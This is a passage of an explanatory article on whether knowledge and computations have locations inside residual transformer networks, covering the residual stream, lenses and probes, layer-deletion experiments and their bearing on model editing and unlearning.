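# Whether computations have a location inside residual networks, and why model editing and unlearning depend on it

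## The residual stream and four meanings of location

In research on neural networks, localization means assigning a behaviour or a piece of knowledge to particular layers, activations or weights in a model. It matters for language models because developers may want to correct an outdated fact, or remove instructions for making a weapon, without retraining the whole model. Both jobs look easier if the fact or the instructions are stored in a particular place. Whether they are stored that way depends a good deal on how the model's layers pass information to one another.

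### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector, called the embedding, has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, one layer after another. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers, each with an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer.

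Attention moves information between tokens. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For token i, a head computes a weight A(i, j) for every token j up to and including i, with the weights adding up to one. Its output is then

head(i) = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the current vector of token j, and W_V and W_O are matrices that the model learned in training. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a head at the last token might put most of its weight on "Needle" and copy over something about that landmark. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer") looks at no other token. It transforms each token's vector separately, with one matrix multiplication, a simple non-linear function and a second matrix multiplication.

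Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here x(l) is a token's vector on entry to layer l, and attention(l) is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. In most designs, the MLP's input already includes attention(l). Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, trace this "residual connection" back to the ResNet architecture of 2016. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe layers as reading from it and writing to it, vocabulary that is still in use. A component here means any part of the network that writes to the stream: a head, an attention sublayer, an MLP or a whole layer. Components in different layers can affect one another only through the stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states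 as a formal proposition.

Applying the update from the embedding x(0) through all L layers gives

x(L) = x(0) + attention(0) + MLP(0) + … + attention(L−1) + MLP(L−1)

so the final vector is the embedding plus everything that any component has written. To predict the next word, the model takes the final vector of the last token, normalizes it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since multiplication distributes over addition, the score for "Seattle" is itself a sum, with one term for each component's output, apart from a common scale factor that the normalization sets.

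### The same vector, early or late

The final vector in the residual stream is a sum, so it doesn't show which layer added each term. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, the first giving the score for "Portland" and the second the score for "Seattle". The embedding is (1, 0), one layer adds (0, 2), and the other layers add nothing. The final vector is (1, 2) and the model answers "Seattle", whether the addition happens at layer 5 or at layer 12.

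The equivalence fails once a layer in between reads the stream. For example, suppose layer 8 has an MLP with a single unit, whose activation is max(0, y − 1), where y is the stream's second coordinate. The unit writes its activation times (0, −2) to the stream.

| Stream after | (0, 2) added at layer 5 | (0, 2) added at layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 5 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
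| Layer 8 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 12 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Answer | Portland | Seattle |

With the early addition, y is 2 when layer 8 reads it, so the activation is 1 and the unit cancels the vector. With the late addition, y is 0 when layer 8 reads it, so the unit stays off. Real networks may well contain such units. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some MLP neurons and attention heads free up room by erasing what other layers have written.

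Any response from layer 8 would break the equality, even a linear one. But a linear response to the added vector would be the same for every prompt, so a corrected vector at layer 12 could reproduce the early addition exactly. The threshold in max(0, y − 1) rules out a single correction for all prompts, because it makes layer 8's response depend on what else is in the stream, which differs from prompt to prompt.

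A second complication is that a location in the stream has two coordinates, a layer and a token position. A vector added at "Needle" can influence the next word only if a later attention head carries it to the last token. If the vector is added there after the final attention sublayer, it has no effect on that prediction, however large it is.

The toy example is unrealistic in that its two coordinates have meanings. In a real model, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads or writes it to match, and get identical behaviour, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to stand for anything. Information is encoded in directions instead. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, so what one component writes will usually overlap with what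 others have written.

Some newer architectures also modify the sum. Hyper-connections, which Xie and colleagues refine, widen the stream into several parallel copies, for example four, and mix them at every layer with a learned matrix. A vector from layer 5 therefore goes through more rounds of mixing than a vector from layer 12. The refinement forces each row and column of the mixing matrices to sum to one, so the average over the copies still accumulates as a plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model with this design. Attention residuals, the subject of *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), depart further from the plain sum. Each sublayer reads a mixture of the earlier outputs with learned weights, so the same vector can count for more or less depending on which layer wrote it. GPT-J, Llama and Qwen, open models that researchers often use for editing experiments, still use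 the plain sum.

### The MLP as a memory with addresses

If everything ends up in one sum, why did anyone expect a fact to have an address? Much of the reason is a reading of the MLP that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put forward. Leaving out constant terms, they write the MLP as

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where K and V are the two weight matrices and f is the non-linear function, for example one that sets negative numbers to zero. Call the i-th row of K a key, k_i, and the i-th row of V a value, v_i. The same expression becomes

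MLP(x) = Σ_i m_i · v_i, with m_i = f(x · k_i)

The MLP takes the dot product of each key with the incoming vector. A good match gives a large activation m_i, and the MLP adds m_i times the value v_i to the stream. Values have the same dimensions as the stream, so multiplying a value by the unembedding matrix shows which words it makes more likely.

On this view, a key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value promotes words that tend to follow that pattern. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs per layer, 65,536 in all. One key in layer 13 responded to text ending in a range of times, such as opening hours, and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. Similarly, a key might match "Space Needle" together with a question about its city, and its value might promote "Seattle". The fact's address would then be a layer number and a row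 number, and changing the fact would mean overwriting that row.

That step goes beyond the formula. The rewriting is plain algebra, and it holds for any MLP of this form, including one with random weights. It guarantees that the output is a weighted sum of rows, but it doesn't show whether training puts a given fact in one row, in four hundred, or in rows spread across several layers. Geva and colleagues describe a layer's output as a composition of hundreds of active memories, which the residual connections then refine from layer to layer. The patterns they found were also mostly phrases and topics, not individual facts about landmarks. Still, the view gave people who wanted to change a model's facts a specific set of weights to edit, and it remains in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a comparison with another interpretability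 method, starts from the same formula.

### Four meanings of location

"Where is the fact?" can mean at least four things, and different experiments bear on each.

| Meaning | Question | Kind of experiment that could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable location | At which layer and token position can a decoder recover the information? | Fit a decoder to the activations there and test it on new prompts |
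| Causal location | Which component or activation, if altered, alters the model's answer? | Remove a component, or swap in its activation from another prompt, and compare the outputs |
| Storage location | Which weights hold the information because training wrote it there? | Fix in advance which weights may learn an item, train, and check that the item depends on them |
| Effective intervention site | Where does a given kind of change produce the wanted behaviour at least cost? | Make the same kind of change at many sites, some of them random, and compare success and side effects |

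The structure of the residual stream gives reasons to expect different answers. Suppose training has stored the Space Needle's city only in the MLP weights of layer 5. When the model processes the prompt, that MLP writes a "Seattle" vector into the stream at "Needle". Unless something deletes it, the vector stays in the sum, so a decoder may find it at layers 6, 10 and 20, although the fact is stored only in layer 5. If a head in layer 15 then carries the vector to the last token, removing that head ruins the answer. This makes the head a causal location, though its weights contain nothing about Seattle and serve every other landmark equally well. An engineer who wants the model to answer "Portland" might do best to change the MLP in layer 9, if a larger vector from there outweighs the original one before the head picks it up.

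Causal tests can also miss a storage location. If the MLPs in layers 5 and 7 both hold the fact and either one suffices, removing just one leaves the answer intact. An experimenter who removed components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Tests of whether a component is necessary (the answer fails without it) and tests of whether it is sufficient (restoring it alone brings the answer back) can also identify different locations.

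Storage is the hardest of the four to observe. It concerns weights, which persist between prompts, but most experiments on a finished model work with activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt. Even if an activation carries a fact, it takes a further inference to conclude that particular weights store it. There is rarely a record of which weights learned what during training, so the clearest evidence comes from models in which the experimenter controlled this from the start.

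Researchers also use a three-way division. Localization is representational if the knowledge can be recovered from a small set of units, causal if intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour, and editable if an update confined to a small region of weights can change the knowledge. The first two closely match readable and causal location. Editable localization is narrower than an effective intervention site because it covers only changes to the model's weights, not changes to activations while the model runs. But its requirement is weaker, because a region can be editable without being the best place to edit. This division has no category for storage, which is worth keeping separate mainly for unlearning, where it matters whether the old information is still in the weights.

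### Why editing and unlearning seem to need an address

Model editing means changing a few weights so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen fact. Researchers usually write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle), and an edit replaces the object. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) lists the usual three criteria. The model should give the new answer to the original request (efficacy) and to rewordings of it (generalization), and its behaviour on unrelated inputs should not change (locality). For example, after an edit to someone's birthplace, the model should give the new birthplace however the question is worded, and its answer about their employer should stay the same.

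Locality, the requirement that an edit leave other facts intact, makes an address seem necessary. The same weights serve many facts, so a change in the wrong place, or in too many places, spoils others. The natural method is to find where the model stores the fact and then update those weights. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) calls this locate-then-edit and counts it among the mainstream approaches. The usual way to locate a fact is causal tracing, which copies activations from an intact run of the model into a corrupted one to see which of them restore the answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues call the assumption behind locate-then-edit reasonable, though their own experiments went against it. Li and colleagues use "address" differently, to mean the set of internal states on which an edit should take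 effect. An edit made in a suitable layer can still take effect on the wrong prompts, or on too few of the right ones.

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. The forget set contains the examples whose knowledge should be removed, and the retain set contains those whose knowledge should stay. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give a strict definition in *Position*. Exact unlearning takes a trained model and returns one that is statistically indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on all the training data except the forget set. Approximate unlearning allows a fixed distance between the two. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for this strict sense, and they object to using it for training a model to refuse certain questions or for making certain outputs less likely.

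Most practical requests are looser than that definition. Someone asks for a model to forget a person, a book or a field of dangerous knowledge, and engineers usually collect texts about the target and use them as the forget set, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Engineers then have to choose what counts as part of the target. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that the retain set in effect settles such questions, because whatever it protects is excluded from what the model should forget.

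Editing and unlearning both need to spare neighbouring knowledge, but editing needs only an effective intervention site, while unlearning also depends on where the knowledge is stored. An edit succeeds once the model reliably gives the new answer, even if "Seattle" is still in the weights and a larger "Portland" vector outweighs it. The same outcome is a failure for unlearning. A change at layer 12 that cancels what layer 5 writes may stop the model from discussing the topic while leaving every weight in layer 5 unchanged, and anyone who can alter the model further might undo the cancellation.

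## Reading intermediate layers with lenses and probes

Of the four kinds of location, the readable one is the easiest to look for, because the experimenter doesn't have to change the model. They only record the residual stream at each layer and try to decode it. A lens turns the stream at a middle layer into a next-token prediction. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a chosen property, such as whether a landmark is in the United States.

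### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the oldest lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens takes the steps that normally follow the last layer (normalization, the unembedding matrix W_U and softmax) and applies them to x(l), the stream on entry to layer l:

LogitLens(x(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(x(l)))

When l = L, this is the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added zero.

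In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the decoded predictions mostly approached the final one gradually. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense, and later layers gave plausible but wrong words, then better ones. For example, after "an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". By the middle layers, the token the model would finally output usually ranked high already.

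In another of nostalgebraist's examples, by contrast, one sentence explained what people sometimes mean by "plasma", and the next began in nearly the same words, so "plasma" was expected again after "when people say". GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked low at that position until the very last layers. At the first "plasma", the early layers preserved the word unusually well. The late rise therefore probably marks where attention copied the word across, and the information had been in the stream at the earlier token all along.

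Part of nostalgebraist's explanation for why networks work in small steps is weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights. A single weight of 12 adds 144 to the penalty, while twelve weights of 1, one in each of twelve layers, add only 12 in total and can produce the same change in the stream. If this argument is right, training favours spreading a computation over many layers, which makes it harder to find in any single layer.

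### Better lenses, and what they add

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer encodes a word in the same direction as the last layer does, but some models don't work this way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) lists GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M among the models on which the lens fails. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token.

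The lens can also be biased, favouring some words over others regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's own averages. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By comparison, the gap between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

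Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

TunedLens_l(x(l)) = LogitLens(A_l · x(l) + b_l)

The matrix A_l maps the directions used at layer l to those used at the final layer. The vector b_l represents the average contribution of the remaining layers, which needn't be zero. Both are trained, with the model frozen, to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final prediction. The tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens on all the models tested, and its predictions again improved from layer to layer.

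A lens with trained parameters might pick up features that the model ignores. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests for this by finding the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output, replacing the stream's component along each direction with its average value, and measuring how much the model's output changes. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89.

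More recent work is less favorable to the tuned lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on models from Anthropic, where they work. On a prompt where the model had to get to "Mars" before answering "red", the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", though only in later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, mostly in place of "Mars", because of how it is trained. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, points out that a map fitted to the final output is rewarded for predicting what later layers will compute. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from b_l, which is the same for every input.

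Gurnee and colleagues propose a Jacobian lens, which replaces A_l with an average derivative. This derivative measures how much the final stream changes, at this token and all later ones, when x(l) changes slightly.

J_l = E[∂x_t′(L) / ∂x_t(l)], averaged over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(x(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · x(l)))

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J_l is the identity matrix. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens recovered that step more often than either older lens, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The review reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes a failed attempt on GPT-2, so the method may work better on some models than others.

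For localization, the disagreement between lenses matters more than which lens is better, because it shows that the layer where an answer becomes readable depends on the decoder as well as the model. On the same activations, "red" first appears at layer 38 with one lens and much later with another.

### Probes, and why a plateau is uninformative

A lens can only show words from the model's vocabulary. A probe can look for any property that the experimenter can label. In its simplest form it is

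p = softmax(W · x(l) + c)

where the experimenter fits W and c on labelled examples and then tests them on new ones. Doing this separately at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

Such curves are easy to misread because the residual stream is a sum of what the layers write. In an invented model with 24 layers, a probe has to tell whether a landmark is in the United States, as half of the examples are. Layer 6 writes +2 along some direction for American landmarks and −2 for the rest. Layer 12 holds its own copy of the fact and writes the same values again. Layer 20 erases everything written so far about the country. Each of the 24 layers also adds unrelated noise with variance 0.1 along that direction. A probe that checks the sign is right with probability Φ(signal / noise), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

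| Stream after layer | Signal | Noise (standard deviation) | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0.71 | 50.0% |
| 6 | ±2 | 0.77 | 99.5% |
| 11 | ±2 | 1.05 | 97.2% |
| 12 | ±4 | 1.10 | 100.0% |
| 19 | ±4 | 1.38 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 0 | 1.41 | 50.0% |

Accuracy stays at or above 97% from layer 6 to layer 19, even though twelve of those fourteen layers write nothing about the country. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays readable until something erases it or noise obscures it. The plateau is therefore almost no evidence of where the model computes the country, and only the rise in accuracy before it gives a hint.

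Even the rise in probe accuracy can mislead someone who looks for a fact at the steepest part of the curve. Layers 6 and 12 write equally large signals, but layer 6 raises accuracy by 49.5 points and layer 12 by only 2.8, because accuracy was already near its ceiling. That person would find one copy of the fact and miss the other. The drop at layer 20 is equally misleading for unlearning. A probe on the last layers would perform at chance, which would suggest the fact was gone even though the weights of layers 6 and 12 still held it.

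In real models, a rise can also mean that an attention head has brought the information from another token, as with "plasma", or that a layer has converted it from a form that a linear probe can't read. These ambiguities matter because researchers have used probes to choose layers for unlearning and attention heads for steering.

A lens can show more directly what a single layer writes by decoding only what that layer adds, rather than the whole sum. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution. It identifies which component writes the answer directly, but it doesn't measure how much removing that component would change the output, because later layers may compensate.

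Probes are also trained, and one with enough parameters may memorize which words go with which labels. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label, training the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. They called the difference selectivity. If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on random ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorize. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

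However, the subtraction is not a clean correction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially. Learning arbitrary labels therefore depends on the representations as well as the probe, for instance on how well the representations keep different words apart.

Control tasks are still used, and they can give very clear results in small models. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed networks that track simple sequences, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On this parity task, probes trained on the true labels reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. This comparison shows that the information is present at a layer, but not whether that layer added it.

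### Refining a guess or computing something new

The gradual convergence that lenses show fits an older idea, iterative inference, which Jastrzębski and colleagues put forward for image-recognition networks in 2017. On this view each layer nudges a running guess in a direction that makes it better. The argument starts from the sum. Let u(k) be everything layer k writes, and let g(k) be the gradient of the prediction error if one decoded the stream at layer k directly. To first order,

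error(x(L)) ≈ error(x(l)) + Σ_{k≥l} u(k) · g(k)

so training that reduces the final error favours updates that point against the gradient, making each product negative.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, far more often than chance would produce. But its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% (0.05 squared) of an update's squared length lay along the direction that would improve the current guess fastest. The layers do refine a guess, but most of each update could serve other purposes.

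Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much later layers change the predictions decoded from earlier ones. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models and describe a pattern of early guesses that later layers refine. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of those early frequent-token predictions.

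Much of the early half of this finding may come from the lens rather than the model. If a tuned lens at layer 1 relies mainly on its constant b_l, as it does in the Anthropic models, it minimizes its error by predicting common words whatever the model is computing. However, Gupta and colleagues report checks on the lens that they think show the guesses reflect the early layers.

A test that doesn't use a lens supports their result for the middle layers. On multiple-choice questions, the lens showed the valid options ("A" to "D") rising to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, before the model chose between them. For the test, they took an activation from a sentiment task and inserted it into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the activation early, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it after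 the transition that the lens had shown.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) makes the strongest case for mere refinement. Most of its experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten random school-maths problems. The length of each layer's output, relative to the length of the stream it joined, fell sharply around the middle of the network. Layers before that point tended to write against what was already in the stream, which looks like erasing, while later layers tended to strengthen it. The logit lens's prediction also began to converge on the final one from about the same point.

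They also skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did, but it barely changed what the layers after it computed and had almost no effect on later tokens. So the late layers mattered, but they worked mostly independently of one another. Harder problems also didn't seem to use more depth. With 20 examples at each level, the typical depth of the influential layers stayed the same as questions required more steps or the maths got harder.

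To see what extra layers do, Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper 14B model. The best fits were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. A linear map is a kind of probe, so a good fit shows that two layers carry similar information but doesn't show that both computed it. A follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), found the same underuse of depth in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B parameters, including versions trained for long reasoning.

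*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found partly different results on a more controlled task. Models read family stories and had to combine between 2 and 10 relationships to name another one, always as a single word. The paper tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length. In every model, the logit lens gave family words high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories, but in several of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it rose several layers earlier for short stories.

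At least one clear case also shows late layers computing in steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and tracked the intermediate results and the answer with the Jacobian lens. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top rank around layer 71. The second, 42, reached it about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed the order. Since 42 isn't an approximation of 49, it is hard to describe this process as refining a guess.

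These results are compatible because they average over different inputs. On most tokens, the model may have little left to compute by the middle of the network, and the later layers adjust probabilities, but on a problem that needs several steps in sequence, a capable model can keep computing well past that point. The ten-problem sample in Llama 3.1 70B seems too small to rule that out.

### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

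*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, stresses that decoded tokens show at most what someone can recover from an activation, not what the model uses. In the toy network, for example, the "Seattle" vector enters at layer 5 and the logit lens gives "Seattle" until layer 8 cancels it, but the model answers "Portland". Something similar may happen in a real model. For the longest family stories, Curth and colleagues could read the right answer from the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50% of the time, but the model gave it only 10% of the time. Its top output was often a blank line of underscores, perhaps because the prompts lacked the format it was trained on.

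Whether a model uses a concept that a lens can read may depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions in the residual stream while it processed the question. Claude then said French when asked for the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task. The lens showed the word "Spanish" in both kinds of task, so the continuation must have depended on some other trace of the language that the swap did not change.

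The reverse also occurs. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models on twelve simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, by adding a vector to the stream. He then checked whether the logit lens could recover the right answer at any layer without steering. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked but the lens did not recover the answer. The opposite happened in only 3. Steering counted as working at 10% accuracy, which is a low threshold, but the difference in depth was large. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable at around layers 28 to 32.

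Some of these failures are due to the limits of the lens, since a small neural-network probe, with a control task to catch memorization, recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. No decoder that Nadaf tried succeeded in the other five. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), however, found the logit lens a strong predictor of where steering works. Both findings could be right if steering usually works where the answer is readable but can also work where it isn't, as the count of 10 against 3 roughly suggests.

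Even when a readable concept drives the answer, where it is stored remains an open question. When Claude is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" can be read from its middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" there changes the answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The concept can therefore be both read and shown to affect the answer at those layers. But the swap changes an activation, and that activation could be the same whether one MLP or ten wrote it.

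## Removing layers and components, and how networks compensate

A more direct way to test which parts of a network an answer depends on is to remove a layer or component and see how the output changes. Reading an activation can't show this, or which parts of the network produced the activation. In residual networks, the output often changes surprisingly little, even when the removed part had been contributing a lot to the answer. This has several possible explanations, with different implications for where the computation takes place.

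### Unrolling a network into paths

The best-known early deletion experiments used image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, rewrote the residual sum as a collection of paths. With three blocks, f, g and h, an input z becomes

z + f(z) + g(z + f(z)) + h(z + f(z) + g(z + f(z)))

The signal can go through or around each of the three blocks, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. One path avoids every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Deleting one block, g, removes the four paths that go through it and leaves the other four. In general, n blocks give 2^n paths, and deleting k blocks leaves 2^(n−k).

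The eight paths are routes through the network, but the output isn't a sum of separate contributions from each, because g is non-linear and g(z + f(z)) doesn't split into one part for z and another for f(z). Counting the paths that survive a deletion therefore doesn't measure how much each one matters.

The main experiments used a 110-layer classifier with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any single block had no noticeable effect, except for a few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. The intact network has 2^54 paths, or about 1.8 × 10^16. Deleting 10 blocks leaves 2^44, about one path in a thousand. (The paper gives one in a million, which must be a slip.) With 10 blocks deleted, the error rate was around 20%, compared with 6.1% for the intact network and 90% for random guessing.

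Deleting 20 blocks caused a severe drop in performance, although 2^34 paths, about 17 billion, were still there. The number of surviving paths is therefore a poor guide to performance. Veit and colleagues argue that their length matters more. After d deletions, the fraction of paths through exactly x blocks that survive is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With 10 of 54 blocks deleted, 34% of the five-block paths survive, but only 1.5% of the 17-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths. Short paths also seemed to do most of the work in training. Almost all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. With 20 deletions, even the five-block paths are down to 9%.

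The order of the blocks mattered surprisingly little. When the experimenters swapped randomly chosen pairs, the error rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. By contrast, deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG, an older design without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance, because the network's only path went through that layer.

Veit and colleagues conclude that the paths don't depend strongly on one another and behave like an ensemble, a group of models that vote. The deletions show that the remaining blocks worked well enough without the missing one, but not whether those blocks kept doing what they had done before, as the voting analogy suggests, or changed what they did.

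### Skipping and reordering layers in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, a larger comparison, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and that models with more layers were more robust. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, so the layers there still contributed something useful when they ran in the wrong order.

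Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, broke the models, leaving them to spread their probability over many words. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers broke the Pythia models in a similar way, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. This may be because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and may encourage redundancy. GPT-2 layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

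If middle layers are so easy to do without, perhaps they all do the same thing. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested this in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and in BERT-Large, an older model with 24. They changed how a block of middle layers ran, without any retraining of Llama:

| Change to the middle layers | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Replace each with a copy of the central layer | Worst of all, soon close to chance |
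| Skip them | Gradual decline |
| Run them in parallel on the same input and average the results | Better than skipping |
| Run them in reverse order | Better than running them in parallel |
| Run them in random order | Among the two least harmful changes |
| Run them in parallel, feed the average back in, and repeat three times | Among the two least harmful changes |

Replacing the middle layers with copies of one another was worse than removing them, so they are not duplicates. This makes some sense because skipping a layer leaves one term out of the residual sum, while repeating a layer may add much the same vector many times and push the stream far from anything the later layers received in training. The success of running the middle layers in random order suggests that they read and write information in a shared format, even though they do different things with it.

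The tolerance also depended on the task. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-maths word problems, fell faster than scores on commonsense questions under most of the changes. Running layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every test except GSM8K. Reordering layers is likely to disrupt a calculation with several steps, because later layers need to use what earlier ones produced.

As the previous section described, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer of Llama 3.1 70B changed the current prediction but barely changed what later layers computed. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences, where skipping early layers usually disturbed later computation more than skipping late ones. Protein models that don't generate their sequences from left to right also had a second region, near the beginning, where skipping a layer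 had little effect.

### Direct effect, total effect and repair

Seeing whether later components react to a deletion requires two measurements. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's score through the residual stream, without passing through any later component. Its total effect is how much the score drops when it is deleted and later components can respond.

direct effect = intact score − score with the component removed and all other outputs held fixed

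total effect = intact score − score with the component removed and later components free to respond

repair = direct effect − total effect

Suppose an attention head contributes 2.0 logits to "Seattle" (a logit is a token's score before softmax). If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower that logit by 2.0. If it falls by only 0.6, later parts of the network have made up 1.4 logits, or 70% of the loss. Ranking heads by total effect alone would place this head below one that contributes 1.0 logit but whose removal is not compensated for.

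The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. For instance, an MLP that writes "Seattle" at the token "Needle" has no direct effect on the next word after "in the city of", because only attention can carry its output to the last token. Its total effect could still be large, because the model may depend entirely on that output to answer "Seattle". A small direct effect is therefore no evidence that a component is unimportant, especially early in the network.

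Researchers can "remove" a component in several ways. Zero ablation sets its output to zero, mean ablation replaces its output with its average output, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other text. Mean and resample ablation usually keep the residual stream closer to a state that occurs naturally, which affects how much repair researchers observe.

### The Hydra effect and backup heads

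In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the score of the token that the intact model ranked highest. To ablate an attention or MLP layer, they replaced the whole layer's output at the last token with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

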